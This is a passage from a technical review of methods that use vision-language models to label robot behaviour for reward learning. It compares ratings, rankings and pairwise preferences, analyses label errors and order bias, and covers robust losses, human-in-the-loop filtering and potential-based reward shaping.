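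The 20 kitchen tasks fall into four groups: picking up, placing, cooling and cleaning objects. ERL-VLM did better than all the competing methods on all four groups and on two of the three Meta-World tasks. On the third, drawer opening, RL-VLM-F was about as good. ERL-VLM also did better than the simulator's own sparse reward on picking up and placing objects.

But the six wins are not independent. Each kitchen has two tasks in a fixed order, and the first is always to pick something up. Luu and colleagues note on their project page that agents trained with RL-VLM-F failed at this first task, so they never got to place, cool or clean anything. This one failure accounts for all four ALFRED wins over RL-VLM-F. The football win is also a little doubtful, because RL-VLM-F did worse in this rerun than Wang and colleagues originally reported. The sweeping and pickup tasks are better evidence.

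The team also tried ERL-VLM on a real Sawyer arm. For each of three tasks, people recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control, Gemini rated the recordings, and the policy trained offline with IQL. The comparison methods were copying the recorded actions and IQL with a reward of 1 at the end of each demonstration. On drawer opening, the success rates were:

| Method | Drawer opening on the real robot, % |
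|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 23 |
| IQL with a sparse reward | 37 |
| IQL with the rating-based reward | 60 |

The other two policies usually failed to place the gripper on the handle. When picking up a banana, they similarly closed the gripper in the wrong place and lifted without a proper grasp. All three methods did well on the easiest task, sweeping a bowl across a line. The VLM-based reward clearly helped, but the experiments included no preference-based reward for comparison.

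The number of grades also affects the results. Luu and colleagues tried two, three and four on two tasks, and four was worst on both. Two worked best for sweeping a cube into a hole and three for opening a drawer, probably because a cube is either in the hole or not, whereas a drawer can be partly open. The best number also varied in tests with human and simulated labellers. When White and colleagues had an expert rate a running robot, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. With ratings computed from the true reward, more grades helped a two-legged walker but hurt a four-legged one. Ratings therefore require choosing the number of grades for each task, while comparisons don't.

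### Is an equal number of queries a fair test?

Each RL-VLM-F query in Meta-World contains two images and each ERL-VLM query contains one, so with 10,000 queries each, RL-VLM-F could show the VLM 20,000 images and ERL-VLM only 10,000. Equal query counts therefore favour comparisons, if anything, and the tie on drawer opening looks better for ratings when measured per image. Ratings can also be reused in many combinations. If the VLM rates seven of ten images bad and three good, those ratings imply 21 comparisons between a good image and a bad one. Showing the same ten images as five pairs gives at most five comparisons.

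In ALFRED, using equal numbers of queries may instead favour ratings. A rating query returns a grade for every step, but a comparison of two whole sequences returns only one preference label. With eight images per sequence, 75 rating queries would produce 525 grades, seven per query, while 75 comparisons would produce at most 75 labels from twice as many images. If ERL-VLM trains on all these grades, its large advantage in the kitchen may come mainly from the number of labels. A preference prompt could also ask for more detailed answers. Giving both methods the same number of queries is reasonable if VLM calls are limited, but it doesn't show which type of label is more informative.

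### Why grades can work where scores failed

Grading works even though VLM Score did badly. Luu and colleagues did not test raw scores, so any explanation for the difference has to come from comparing separate experiments.

Wang's score-based reward model probably failed because of how it was trained. It output zero throughout, and reward models trained on ratings failed in much the same way without stratified sampling. This suggests that the problem was unbalanced data, rather than the VLM seeing one image at a time. Raw scores might do much better with balanced batches, which would be easy to test.

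The available answers also differ. ERL-VLM's middle grade covers a partly open drawer, while VLM Score's prompt defined only the score for success. Fitting a reward model to ratings also requires less consistency from the VLM. A model trained to reproduce scores treats 0.4 as twice 0.2, so the VLM has to use those numbers consistently. The rating formula uses only the order of the grades and adjusts its boundaries to match how often the VLM gives each one.

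The poor results with four grades fit this explanation, because they suggest that VLMs can reliably sort images into only a few categories. Klissarov and colleagues also got poor results with six-level scores in NetHack, though they didn't use a reward model to average out the noise.

With only two grades, the VLM is a success detector. The reward model can still give partial credit if it is less sure that an attempt failed when the cube is next to the hole than when it is far away. But the labels don't require this, whereas a comparison between two failed attempts can show directly which came closer.

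### Ranking several images at once

If the aim is to get more from each query, the VLM could also compare more than two images. People find long rankings tiring, but a VLM can produce thousands of them. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rank three, four or five images from best to worst. They fitted the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on:

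P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(r₍ₖ₎) / (exp(r₍ₖ₎) + … + exp(r₍K₎))

Here r₍₁₎ is the reward of the top-ranked image and K is the number of images. For example, suppose three images of drawers have rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of picking the first from all three is about 0.44, and the probability of then picking the second over the third is about 0.57. The last choice is certain, so the full ranking has a probability of about 0.25, compared with 1/6 for a random order. With two images, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

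Researchers can also split each ranking into pairs and fit those with Bradley-Terry, instead of fitting the ranking whole. Three images give three pairs, four give six and five give ten. Katkuri and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that keeping the ranking whole makes better use of the data, but in one case in the same literature, splitting worked better in practice.

They tested both on three Meta-World tasks, with a transparent robot and camera positions chosen for each task. After a warm-up phase, each training round consisted of one 500-step attempt and four new groups of images, drawn at random from the replay buffer. There were 182 such rounds, hence 728 rankings in total. RL-VLM-F got the same number of pairs but needed 1,456 calls, because it uses two calls per pair. A simpler pairwise method asked for the better image in a single call. These are the average final success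 rates over five runs:

| Labels and fitting method | Drawer opening, % | Door closing, % | Button pressing, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
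| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| Pairs, one call each | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Oracle baseline | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 |

Katkuri and colleagues conclude that rankings are competitive, because at least one ranking size did about as well as the other methods on every task. But that conclusion depends on picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results, and the best size differed between tasks. On door closing and button pressing, individual runs of the same method ranged from complete failure to near-perfect success. When the team compared Plackett-Luce against splitting at each ranking size, only one of the nine differences was significant before correction for multiple tests, and none was afterwards.

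Four rankings of four images imply 24 comparisons per round, compared with four from the pairwise methods, but the average success rates are similar. One reason may be that the prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle. A VLM given three images of a shut drawer must order them arbitrarily, which is the problem ERL-VLM was meant to avoid. The comparisons within a ranking also overlap, so one misjudged image affects every pair that includes it.

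The choice of images made a much bigger difference. In a test on the drawer task with one ranking of three images per round, random selection led to 27% success over three runs. Choosing images from different stages of the task raised this to 93%, also with 182 rankings. Three runs are not many, but all three improved, the weakest from 0 to 80%.

### Two rewards from the same comparisons

VLM-AR3L, a method by Chen and colleagues, also gets more out of ordinary comparisons, by training two reward models on the same preference labels. The "absolute" model gives each image a number, as in RL-VLM-F. Despite its name, it learns from comparisons, not grades. The "relative" model is the network that solved the task of moving around a ring by judging whether the agent had made progress since an earlier image.

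The relative network turns each image into 128 numbers, joins the two sets and outputs the probability that the first image is better. Let p₊ be this probability with the current image first, and p₋ the probability with the earlier image first. The relative reward is then

- 1 if p₊ > 0.52 and p₋ < 0.48
- −1 if p₋ > 0.52 and p₊ < 0.48
- 0 otherwise

The threshold is barely above one half, so most of the filtering comes from requiring the two orders to agree. The policies did clearly worse without this check.

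The check also lets the relative network use abstentions, which the absolute model discards. Chen and colleagues label these pairs as if the first image were better. If the network learns to favour the first of two indistinguishable images, it will do so in both orders, so the two predictions will contradict each other and the reward will be 0, as it should be.

The policy trains on the average of the absolute and relative rewards, so an image with an absolute reward of 0.3 gets a combined reward of 0.65 if the agent has just made progress, 0.15 if nothing has changed and −0.35 if it has gone backwards. The absolute reward has a value even when the agent stands still, and the relative reward is more stable when the reward model changes during training.

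Chen and colleagues tried doing without the second network by subtracting the absolute reward of the earlier image from that of the current one. This worked less well, because the difference is often small and errors in both absolute rewards carry over into it. The second network needs no extra queries. The method labels 50 pairs per 1,000 steps, about a twentieth of the queries needed to ask the VLM about progress at every step.

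On the six simpler tasks, including the three from Meta-World, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% at their best checkpoints, which left no room for improvement. In Minecraft, VLM-AR3L did better at fighting a spider and milking a cow, and it also raised success at shearing a sheep from 47% to 70% and at hunting a cow from 29% to 52%. The hand-written dense reward reached 67% on shearing and 58% on hunting, so the learned reward was roughly as good. Each figure comes from three runs.

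The benefit of the relative reward is still unproven for robot arms, and an agent could exploit it. Undoing progress and repeating it should earn the agent nothing overall, because the losses cancel the gains. But if a drawer slides shut too slowly for the network to detect a change over 16 steps, the agent loses no reward when the drawer closes and can earn the reward for opening it repeatedly.

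## How often the labels are wrong, and what wrong labels do

Published accuracies for VLM labels range from slightly below chance to about 90%. Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn, because some kinds of error harm learning much more than others.

### Measured accuracy

Most tests use simulated tasks, but Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, used clips of real robots. They wanted to judge automatically whether a robot had completed its task, so they gave GPT-5 the instruction and 32 images from each of 100 clips, and compared its judgments with people's.

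| Source | Model | What it judged | Yardstick | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues, 2025 (ratings) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single images, three Meta-World tasks | Success or failure in the simulator | Sweeping 90, football 67, drawer 65 |
| Luu and colleagues, 2025 (offline learning) | Gemini | Pairs of segments, four Meta-World tasks | Ground-truth preferences | Plate sliding 81, drawer 70, door 70, sweeping 69 |
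| Müller and Kudenko, 2026 | Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | Pairs of images, four Meta-World tasks | Distances in the simulator | 48 to 59 |
| Müller and Kudenko, 2026 | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | Pairs of images, three Franka Kitchen tasks | Distances in the simulator | 60 to 75 |
| Wu and Gao, 2026 | GPT-5 | 100 clips of real robots | Human verdicts | 78 |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Guessing gets about half of the pairs right, but the baseline accuracy for ratings depends on the images. If two thirds of a demonstration passes before the drawer counts as open, a labeller that always answers "bad" is right two thirds of the time. When Luu and colleagues used three grades, they counted only the "bad" and "good" ratings. Meta-World counts a drawer as open only past a set distance, which the prompt didn't mention, so some of the errors may be sensible ratings of a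 nearly open drawer.

In their offline comparison, Luu and colleagues collected 10,000 labels per task and showed Gemini the first, middle and last image of each segment. Gemini labeled 36% of the plate pairs equal, but only 3% of the drawer pairs. The accuracy figures appear to exclude pairs labeled equal, which may partly explain why accuracy was highest on the plate task, since Gemini could label the harder pairs equal.

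GPT-5's mistakes were mostly missed successes. On the 100 clips, half successes and half failures, it correctly labelled 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90) but only 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66). An untrained robot fails far more than half the time, which makes false successes more common. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a model with these error rates would correctly label 33 of the successes but also label 95 failures as successes, so almost three quarters of its "success" labels would be wrong.

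The choice of model matters. On the same image pairs, Chen and colleagues measured 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and at most 68% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from more recent models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-32B) with rankings by human experts. The models' pairwise comparisons agreed with the experts better than the models' scores did. Errors probably remain a problem with newer models, since none of the methods that Katkuri and colleagues tested with GPT-5.6 Luna came close to their oracle baseline on average.

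### Every pair in both orders

Müller and Kudenko ran the most detailed of these tests. For each task, they took 100 images from two to four expert attempts and asked the VLM about all 10,000 ordered pairs, including each image paired with itself. The correct answer was the image in which the object was closer to its goal or, if the object was equally close in both, the image in which the gripper was closer to the object.

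A labeller that always picks the image in the same position is 49.5% accurate, because it is right on half of the 9,900 pairs of different images and wrong on the 100 identical pairs, where the correct answer is "no preference". The accuracies below exclude every pair for which the VLM gave no preference.

| Task | Picked first image, % | Picked second image, % | No preference, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
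| Button pressing (Ovis2) | 19 | 81 | 0 | 59.4 |
| Window opening (Ovis2) | 6 | 94 | 0 | 54.7 |
| Drawer opening (Ovis2) | 6 | 93 | 1 | 47.7 |
| Door opening (Ovis2) | 11 | 89 | 0 | 48.5 |
| Microwave (Qwen3-VL) | 54 | 40 | 6 | 75.3 |
| Top-left burner (Qwen3-VL) | 54 | 41 | 6 | 70.2 |
| Light switch (Qwen3-VL) | 37 | 56 | 7 | 60.4 |

Since every pair appeared in both orders, an accurate labeller would pick the second image about half the time. Ovis2 was biased towards the second image, picking it at least 80% of the time on every task. On window opening, it picked the first image so rarely that its accuracy could not have exceeded about 56%, even if all those picks were right.

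The actual score was close to that ceiling. The counts imply that when Ovis2 did pick the first image, it was right about 90% of the time for the window, about three quarters of the time for the button, and about a third of the time for the drawer. So Ovis2 could apparently recognise progress with the window, though its bias usually hid this, but not with the drawer. The overall accuracies, 54.7% for the window and 47.7% for the drawer, make the two tasks look much more alike than they were.

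Qwen3-VL had a much weaker order bias, and the direction of the bias varied by task. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model, because the kitchen tasks had different images and a prompt with an added task description.

The 10,000 queries cover only 100 images per task, all from successful attempts, so the test provides little evidence about the failed attempts that fill the replay buffer early in training. Many of the pairs also show nearly the same moment, which makes the test harder than one with more varied images.

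There is only weak evidence for Müller and Kudenko's suggestion that a low rate of "no preference" answers could be a sign of accurate labels. Qwen3-VL answered "no preference" slightly more often on the microwave task than on the burner task, yet it was more accurate on the microwave task. Gemini was most accurate on the plate task, where it gave the most "no preference" answers.

### Where the errors come from

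The most obvious cause of wrong labels is that the two images look alike. Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs from their seven tasks into ten groups by the difference in true task progress. As the difference grew, accuracy generally rose, and wrong answers and abstentions became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, the VLM gave more correct labels than incorrect ones. Errors on similar images tend to do the least harm, since the two rewards should be almost equal anyway, but a policy may need these comparisons to learn the last few centimetres of a task.

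Sometimes the image doesn't show enough to label it correctly. A fixed camera gives a flat view, so depth is hard to judge, and the gripper can hide the handle. Müller and Kudenko point out that this may make it impossible for the model to match some ground-truth labels. In the dressing experiment by Venkataraman and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to recognize from some angles that the robot was holding the garment.

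Müller and Kudenko suspect that Ovis2 failed on the drawer and the door because the simulated objects, a bright green drawer and a solid black door with an odd handle, were unlike anything in its training data. Gemini scored about 70% on Meta-World's drawer and door tasks in the offline comparison, so a stronger model can apparently handle such objects, at least in those images.

Other errors arise because the question put to the VLM is ambiguous. Suppose that in one image the drawer is further open but the robot has lost its grip, while in the other the robot is holding the handle firmly but has pulled less. Which image is better depends on whether progress or control matters more, and a goal such as "to open the drawer" doesn't specify that. The standard used to score the labels ranks the images by a rule that the VLM never receives. In the test by Müller and Kudenko, a VLM that ignored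 the gripper could only guess or abstain when the object was in the same place in both images. On the sweeping task, the benchmark's reward includes points for grasping the cube, so Wang and colleagues may have counted some good labels as errors.

Luu and colleagues also found that Gemini sometimes gave identical segments different ratings, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. They consider this minor because accuracy varied by only about four percentage points over ten repeats. But a stable accuracy of 65% still means that about a third of the ratings are wrong each time. The number of grades also affected the ratings. With three grades, the drawer ratings mostly rose as the drawer opened, but with two or four, Gemini was less consistent and sometimes gave a fully completed task a bad rating.

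Different types of label also sometimes contradict each other. Wang, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, and do the same for answers to questions about the videos. In 20% of the training pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score, so at least one of the two labels must be wrong. But the comparisons rarely contradicted each other. Fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

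Finally, a label can be correct by all of these measures and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied whether video-language models could act as critics, catching undesirable behaviour that a check for task success would miss. A robot might open a drawer by yanking it so hard that the contents spill. A ground-truth label based on the drawer's position would count this as success, and a VLM that sees only the open drawer would probably give the same label. High accuracy against such ground-truth labels therefore doesn't show that the reward captures everything the user cares about.

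### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose an accurate labeller would prefer a half-open drawer to a shut one 90% of the time. Now flip a quarter of its labels at random. The half-open drawer wins if the label favoured it and was not flipped, or opposed it and was flipped:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference that fits these labels falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The reward has shrunk by more than half, but the half-open drawer still gets more. The same holds for any flip rate e below one half:

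noisy preference − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (true preference − ½)

The factor 1 − 2e is positive, so random flips weaken every preference without reversing any of them.

This assumes there are enough labels to average out the noise. If the reward model effectively takes a majority vote over five similar pairs, it ranks the drawers correctly 99% of the time with the original labels and 84% with the noisy ones. Random errors therefore do more harm to a method that makes few queries.

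Order bias has the same effect as random flips if the method puts each pair in random order. If 80% of the answers are "second" regardless of the images, those labels are random with respect to the drawers. The preference of 0.9 falls to 0.58, and the reward difference falls to about 0.32. But if a method always showed the later image second, the same bias would favour later images, and the reward model would learn to treat the passage of time as progress.

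A systematic error depends on what the images show or how the method presents them. Suppose the gripper sometimes hides the gap of a half-open drawer, and the VLM then prefers the shut drawer in 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward for the half-open drawer minus that for the shut one is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so the reward model ranks the shut drawer higher. More labels with the same error only make the wrong ranking more certain.

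Overall accuracy can hide this. If such pairs make up 10% of the total and the VLM labels 95% of the others correctly, its accuracy is 87.5%. That is higher than the 75% accuracy of a perfect labeller with a quarter of its answers flipped, but only the VLM's labels train the robot to avoid half-open drawers.

Segment length can also be a misleading cue. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer*, a large reward model, partly on comparisons between videos. They gave both videos in a pair the same number of images so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality.

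### What the errors do to the policy

The offline experiments by Luu and colleagues offer a fairly direct measure of the damage. They trained policies straight from preference labels, once with Gemini's labels and once with ground-truth labels:

| Task | Gemini labels correct, % | Success with Gemini labels, % | Success with ground-truth labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 70 | 85 | 87 |
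| Door opening | 70 | 71 | 85 |
| Sweeping | 69 | 66 | 84 |
| Plate sliding | 81 | 59 | 57 |

Gemini's accuracy was almost the same on the first three tasks, but its errors lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points on the drawer, 14 on the door and 18 on sweeping. The exact gaps are uncertain, since each result comes from four runs with a spread of roughly 3 to 10 points, and the team tuned some settings for Gemini's labels. Still, the difference between the drawer and sweeping is large enough to suggest that something important besides accuracy affects success, possibly the type of error or how much precision the task requires.

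Müller and Kudenko found a similar mismatch when they ran RL-VLM-F with a success reward added to the learned one. Compared with using the success reward alone, adding the learned reward helped on the window-opening (55% of labels correct) and microwave (75%) tasks, but interfered with learning on the button (59%), burner (70%) and light switch (60%) tasks. On the drawer and door tasks, where label accuracy was at chance, returns were lower than with the success reward alone.

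The window labels helped at 55% accuracy, while the burner labels did harm at 70%. One possible explanation is that most of the window errors came from order bias, which acts like random flips when the pairs are in random order. Order bias accounts for few of the burner errors, so more of them must have come from misjudging the images. Müller and Kudenko blame label errors for the poor policies, but they didn't trace which errors the policies had learned from, and the tasks also differ in difficulty.

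They did test random errors separately, by flipping a set share of perfect labels on the door task, with 20 runs per setting. Learning sped up once at least 60% of the labels were correct. This result is encouraging for noisy labellers, but it can't show how much systematic error a policy tolerates. Their method also uses the learned reward only as a hint alongside a true success reward, so mistakes do less harm.

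Without a true reward, training provides no signal that the reward model is wrong. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it favours behaviour with high learned rewards. For example, ten equally good states might have learned rewards with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The state with the highest learned reward would be overrated by about 0.15 on average, and the policy would be trained to reach it. Training can also lead the policy to behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

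Collecting labels throughout training helps limit this kind of exploitation. Once the policy visits the overrated state often, the VLM judges it in new pairs, and those labels correct the reward model. *ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for models that predict robot videos. It regularly updates a small reward model with a large judge's scores of new videos, so that training can't keep exploiting the small model's mistakes.

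New labels don't help if the VLM keeps making the same mistake. For example, if it always mistakes a gripper resting on the handle for an opening drawer, a policy that leaves the gripper there will keep getting good labels even though the drawer stays shut. The reward model's training loss will still fall as the model learns to match the VLM's labels more closely.

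## Learning from unreliable labels

Researchers have tried to limit the damage from wrong labels by changing the loss function, passing doubtful pairs to a person, and restricting how much the learned reward can affect the policy.

### A loss that reacts less to surprising labels

Cross-entropy reacts most strongly to labels that the reward model considers unlikely. This corrects a bad reward model quickly, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence. Luu and colleagues therefore trained ERL-VLM with mean absolute error (MAE) instead. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the VLM's answer, the two losses are

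cross-entropy = −ln P

MAE = 1 − P

(ERL-VLM uses twice this MAE, which makes no difference to the argument.) As P approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while MAE never exceeds 1. For a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of each loss shows how hard one label pulls on the reward difference:

| Probability the reward model gave to the label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under MAE |
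|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With MAE, a label to which the reward model gave a probability of 1% has almost no effect on training. That is good if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the reward model is slow to correct its mistake. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes MAE as difficult to optimise, and this difficulty is why researchers keep looking for other robust losses.

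The theory comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to a constant. For a comparison, MAE is 1 − P for one answer and P for the other, so the sum is always 1. Now flip a share e of the labels at random:

expected MAE = (1 − e) × MAE + e × (1 − MAE) = e + (1 − 2e) × MAE

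The MAE on the right is the loss on the correct labels. As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the reward model with the lowest loss on the correct labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. With k possible labels, the limit on e is (k − 1)/k if the errors are spread evenly, so with three grades, up to two thirds of the ratings can be wrong.

VLM errors are not spread evenly, so Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's extra conditions for uneven errors apply, including that the correct label is still more likely than any particular wrong one. That condition fails if the gripper hides the gap of a half-open drawer and the VLM prefers the shut drawer in 80% of comparisons. MAE makes this mistake worse than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy would fit a probability of 0.8, but MAE is lowest when the majority answer gets the highest possible probability, so it pushes the two rewards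 as far apart as possible. For the same reason, a reward model trained with MAE doesn't learn how strong a three-to-one preference is.

With enough labels, random flips don't reverse a ranking under cross-entropy either, so MAE should help mainly when labels are scarce and the network starts to memorise wrong ones.

Experiments on switching to MAE give mixed results. The switch was the most useful of the changes in ERL-VLM, which uses ratings. When Luu and colleagues made the same switch in RL-VLM-F, which uses preferences, the policies improved only slightly. Müller and Kudenko also used preferences and found no real difference between the two losses on four Meta-World tasks.

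Luu and colleagues suggest that ambiguous comparisons hurt RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels do. Müller and Kudenko point to the order bias of their VLM, which mostly shrinks the differences between rewards. This does little harm to their method because it needs only the ranking of the rewards. The cap on rewards in RL-VLM-F probably matters too. It keeps P above 0.12, so cross-entropy weights a label at most about eight times as heavily as MAE does.

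Given the large gain for ratings, the experiments probably used a value well above 1 for the constant k in the rating formula. At k = 1, P varies so little that the choice of loss should hardly matter, whereas at k = 30, cross-entropy can give a contradicted label hundreds of millions of times the weight that MAE does.

Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that keeps cross-entropy but softens the labels. If a tenth of the labels are assumed to be random, a "good" rating becomes about 93% good, 3% average and 3% bad. Luu and colleagues tested only this value, on one task, drawer opening, and found it ineffective. They think the error rate is too hard to estimate in advance. The assumed 10% was probably too low, since about a third of Gemini's drawer ratings disagreed with the simulator.

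### Sending doubtful pairs to a person

A robust loss has to discount all surprising labels alike, but if a person can do some of the labelling, the method can ask them which answer is correct. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combines cheap automatic labels with a limited number of human ones. Its method, PrefVLM, gets the automatic labels from LIV, an embedding model that works like CLIP but was designed for robotics, instead of prompting a large VLM. For each of two 50-step segments, PrefVLM adds up the similarity between every image and the task description, then labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

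These labels are noisy, so PrefVLM checks each one against the current reward model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a label that simply picks one side, the KL divergence equals −ln P, the cross-entropy loss. PrefVLM sorts the labels by this number:

- **Low:** the reward model trains on the label as it is.
- **Above 6.9:** the reward model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand, so PrefVLM flips it.
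- **In between:** the pair is doubtful, and a person labels a random sample of such pairs, as far as the budget allows.

The idea comes from *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* derives a minimum KL divergence for wrong labels from ρ, the highest loss among the labels trusted so far. PrefVLM sets its lower threshold with a version of this bound:

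threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β × (standard deviation of the KL divergences)

The last term allows for continuing changes in the robot's behaviour, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold falls from about 3.2 to 2.2. At first PrefVLM treats a label as reliable if the reward model gives it a probability above 4%, but later the probability must be above 11%.

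The human labels also improve LIV. Ghosh and colleagues leave LIV itself unchanged and train small layers on top of its image and text vectors. These layers learn from the human comparisons and from predicting the robot's action given the images before and after it, which needs no labels. Without the prediction task, success rose at first and then fell, because the human labels were for the early policy's clumsy behavior and became less relevant as the robot improved.

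On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000, averaged over five runs. Layers trained on one task also helped with a related one. With layers trained on closing a window, PrefVLM needed only 500 labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000 on opening it. Giving people random pairs instead of the doubtful ones worked less well, though still better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels.

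Without any human labels, the filter failed. The reward model learned LIV's mistakes, and the filter then amplified them by comparing new labels with that model. Systematic errors are a problem here because they form a pattern that a network can learn early. If LIV always prefers the segment in which the gripper hides the drawer, the reward model will soon learn the same preference, and the filter will treat the wrong labels as trustworthy.

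A year later, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presented a method called ROVED. The paper has the same five authors as the PrefVLM paper, and ROVED uses the same sorting rule and extra layers, but the paper doesn't cite PrefVLM. ROVED is best understood as an extended version of PrefVLM, so its results are not an independent replication.

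The new experiments cover eight Meta-World tasks. ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many checked labels on most of them, and with 64% fewer on button pressing, 67% fewer on sweeping and 80% fewer on drawer opening. When the team first trained the extra layers on door opening, ROVED needed only 2,500 labels on drawer opening to match PEBBLE with 25,000. That 90% reduction doesn't count the labels used for door opening. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, one person would still need two to three and a half hours to provide 2,500 labels.

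ROVED can also send its doubtful pairs to a large VLM instead of a person. On a few tasks where Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled these pairs, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. The embedding model still provided the routine labels.

The savings may be smaller when real people give the labels. The PrefVLM paper calls its labels human but describes no participants, and the ROVED paper uses the term "oracle". A program probably produced these labels from the true reward, as in PEBBLE. Such a program can label any pair without difficulty, but a person may also struggle with the pairs that the method flags as doubtful.

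Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, rebuilt PrefVLM from its description because the code was not public. Their version averaged only 18.6% success on seven Meta-World tasks, with 64% on the drawer task and 7% on sweeping. They don't report how many of the 21,000 labels used were human, and a rebuilt method can differ from the original in ways that matter. The result is therefore weak evidence against PrefVLM, but it does suggest that the method is hard to reproduce.

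### Using the learned reward only as a hint

If the robot already has a correct but sparse reward, the learned reward only has to help it find the first success. Potential-based shaping adds such help without changing which policy is best. It gives every state a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising the state is, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

added reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

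Over an attempt of three steps, the added terms contribute the following to the return:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

In an attempt of any length, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except the first and last terms. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ₀ remains. That term depends only on where the attempt started, so every policy loses the same amount and their order stays the same, however wrong the potentials are.

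Suppose the VLM always mistakes a gripper resting on the handle for an opening drawer, and the reward model gives that state 0.8 and other states 0.2. If these outputs are used directly as rewards, the robot receives 0.8 for every step the gripper stays there. With shaping and γ = 0.99, it receives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.2, or about 0.59, once for reaching the handle, then 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.008, for each further step there. Moving away and coming back gains nothing overall, because the penalty for leaving roughly cancels the reward for returning.

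Müller and Kudenko call their version VLM-PBRS. It trains a reward model on image pairs much as RL-VLM-F does, but with one VLM call per pair, and turns its output r into a potential:

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r)), or 0 in a final state

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the success reward of 1, so a step that achieves the goal always has a positive total reward. The potential changes whenever the reward model does, but earlier theoretical work cited by Müller and Kudenko shows that the guarantee still holds.

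The tests of VLM-PBRS covered four Meta-World and three Franka Kitchen tasks, with five runs each. Learning was faster with VLM-PBRS than with the success reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the drawer and door tasks, where the VLM's labels were no better than chance. On button pressing, learning was also faster than with the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, which sometimes led to a worse final policy. Learning was slower and less reliable in Franka Kitchen than in Meta-World.

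The comparison with RL-VLM-F shows the benefit of shaping most clearly because both methods used the same VLMs and success reward. Adding the learned reward directly did harm on five of these seven tasks, while shaping never lowered returns below those of the success reward alone.

But this was a hard test for RL-VLM-F, which Wang and colleagues designed for much larger VLMs and a two-stage prompt. Müller and Kudenko used small VLMs and a single prompt. The learned reward also appears to have ranged from 0 to 1 at every step, so a state that only looked good could receive almost as much reward as success. The results show that shaping is safer when labels are poor, but not that it would beat RL-VLM-F with a strong VLM.

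Müller and Kudenko randomly flipped labels in their door test. Among labels that were better than chance, gains began at 60% accuracy. They also tried labels that were mostly or always wrong. With these, the robot at first learned more slowly than with the success reward alone, because the potentials steered it away from the goal. It still learned the task, and even the runs with only wrong labels eventually did better than those without shaping.

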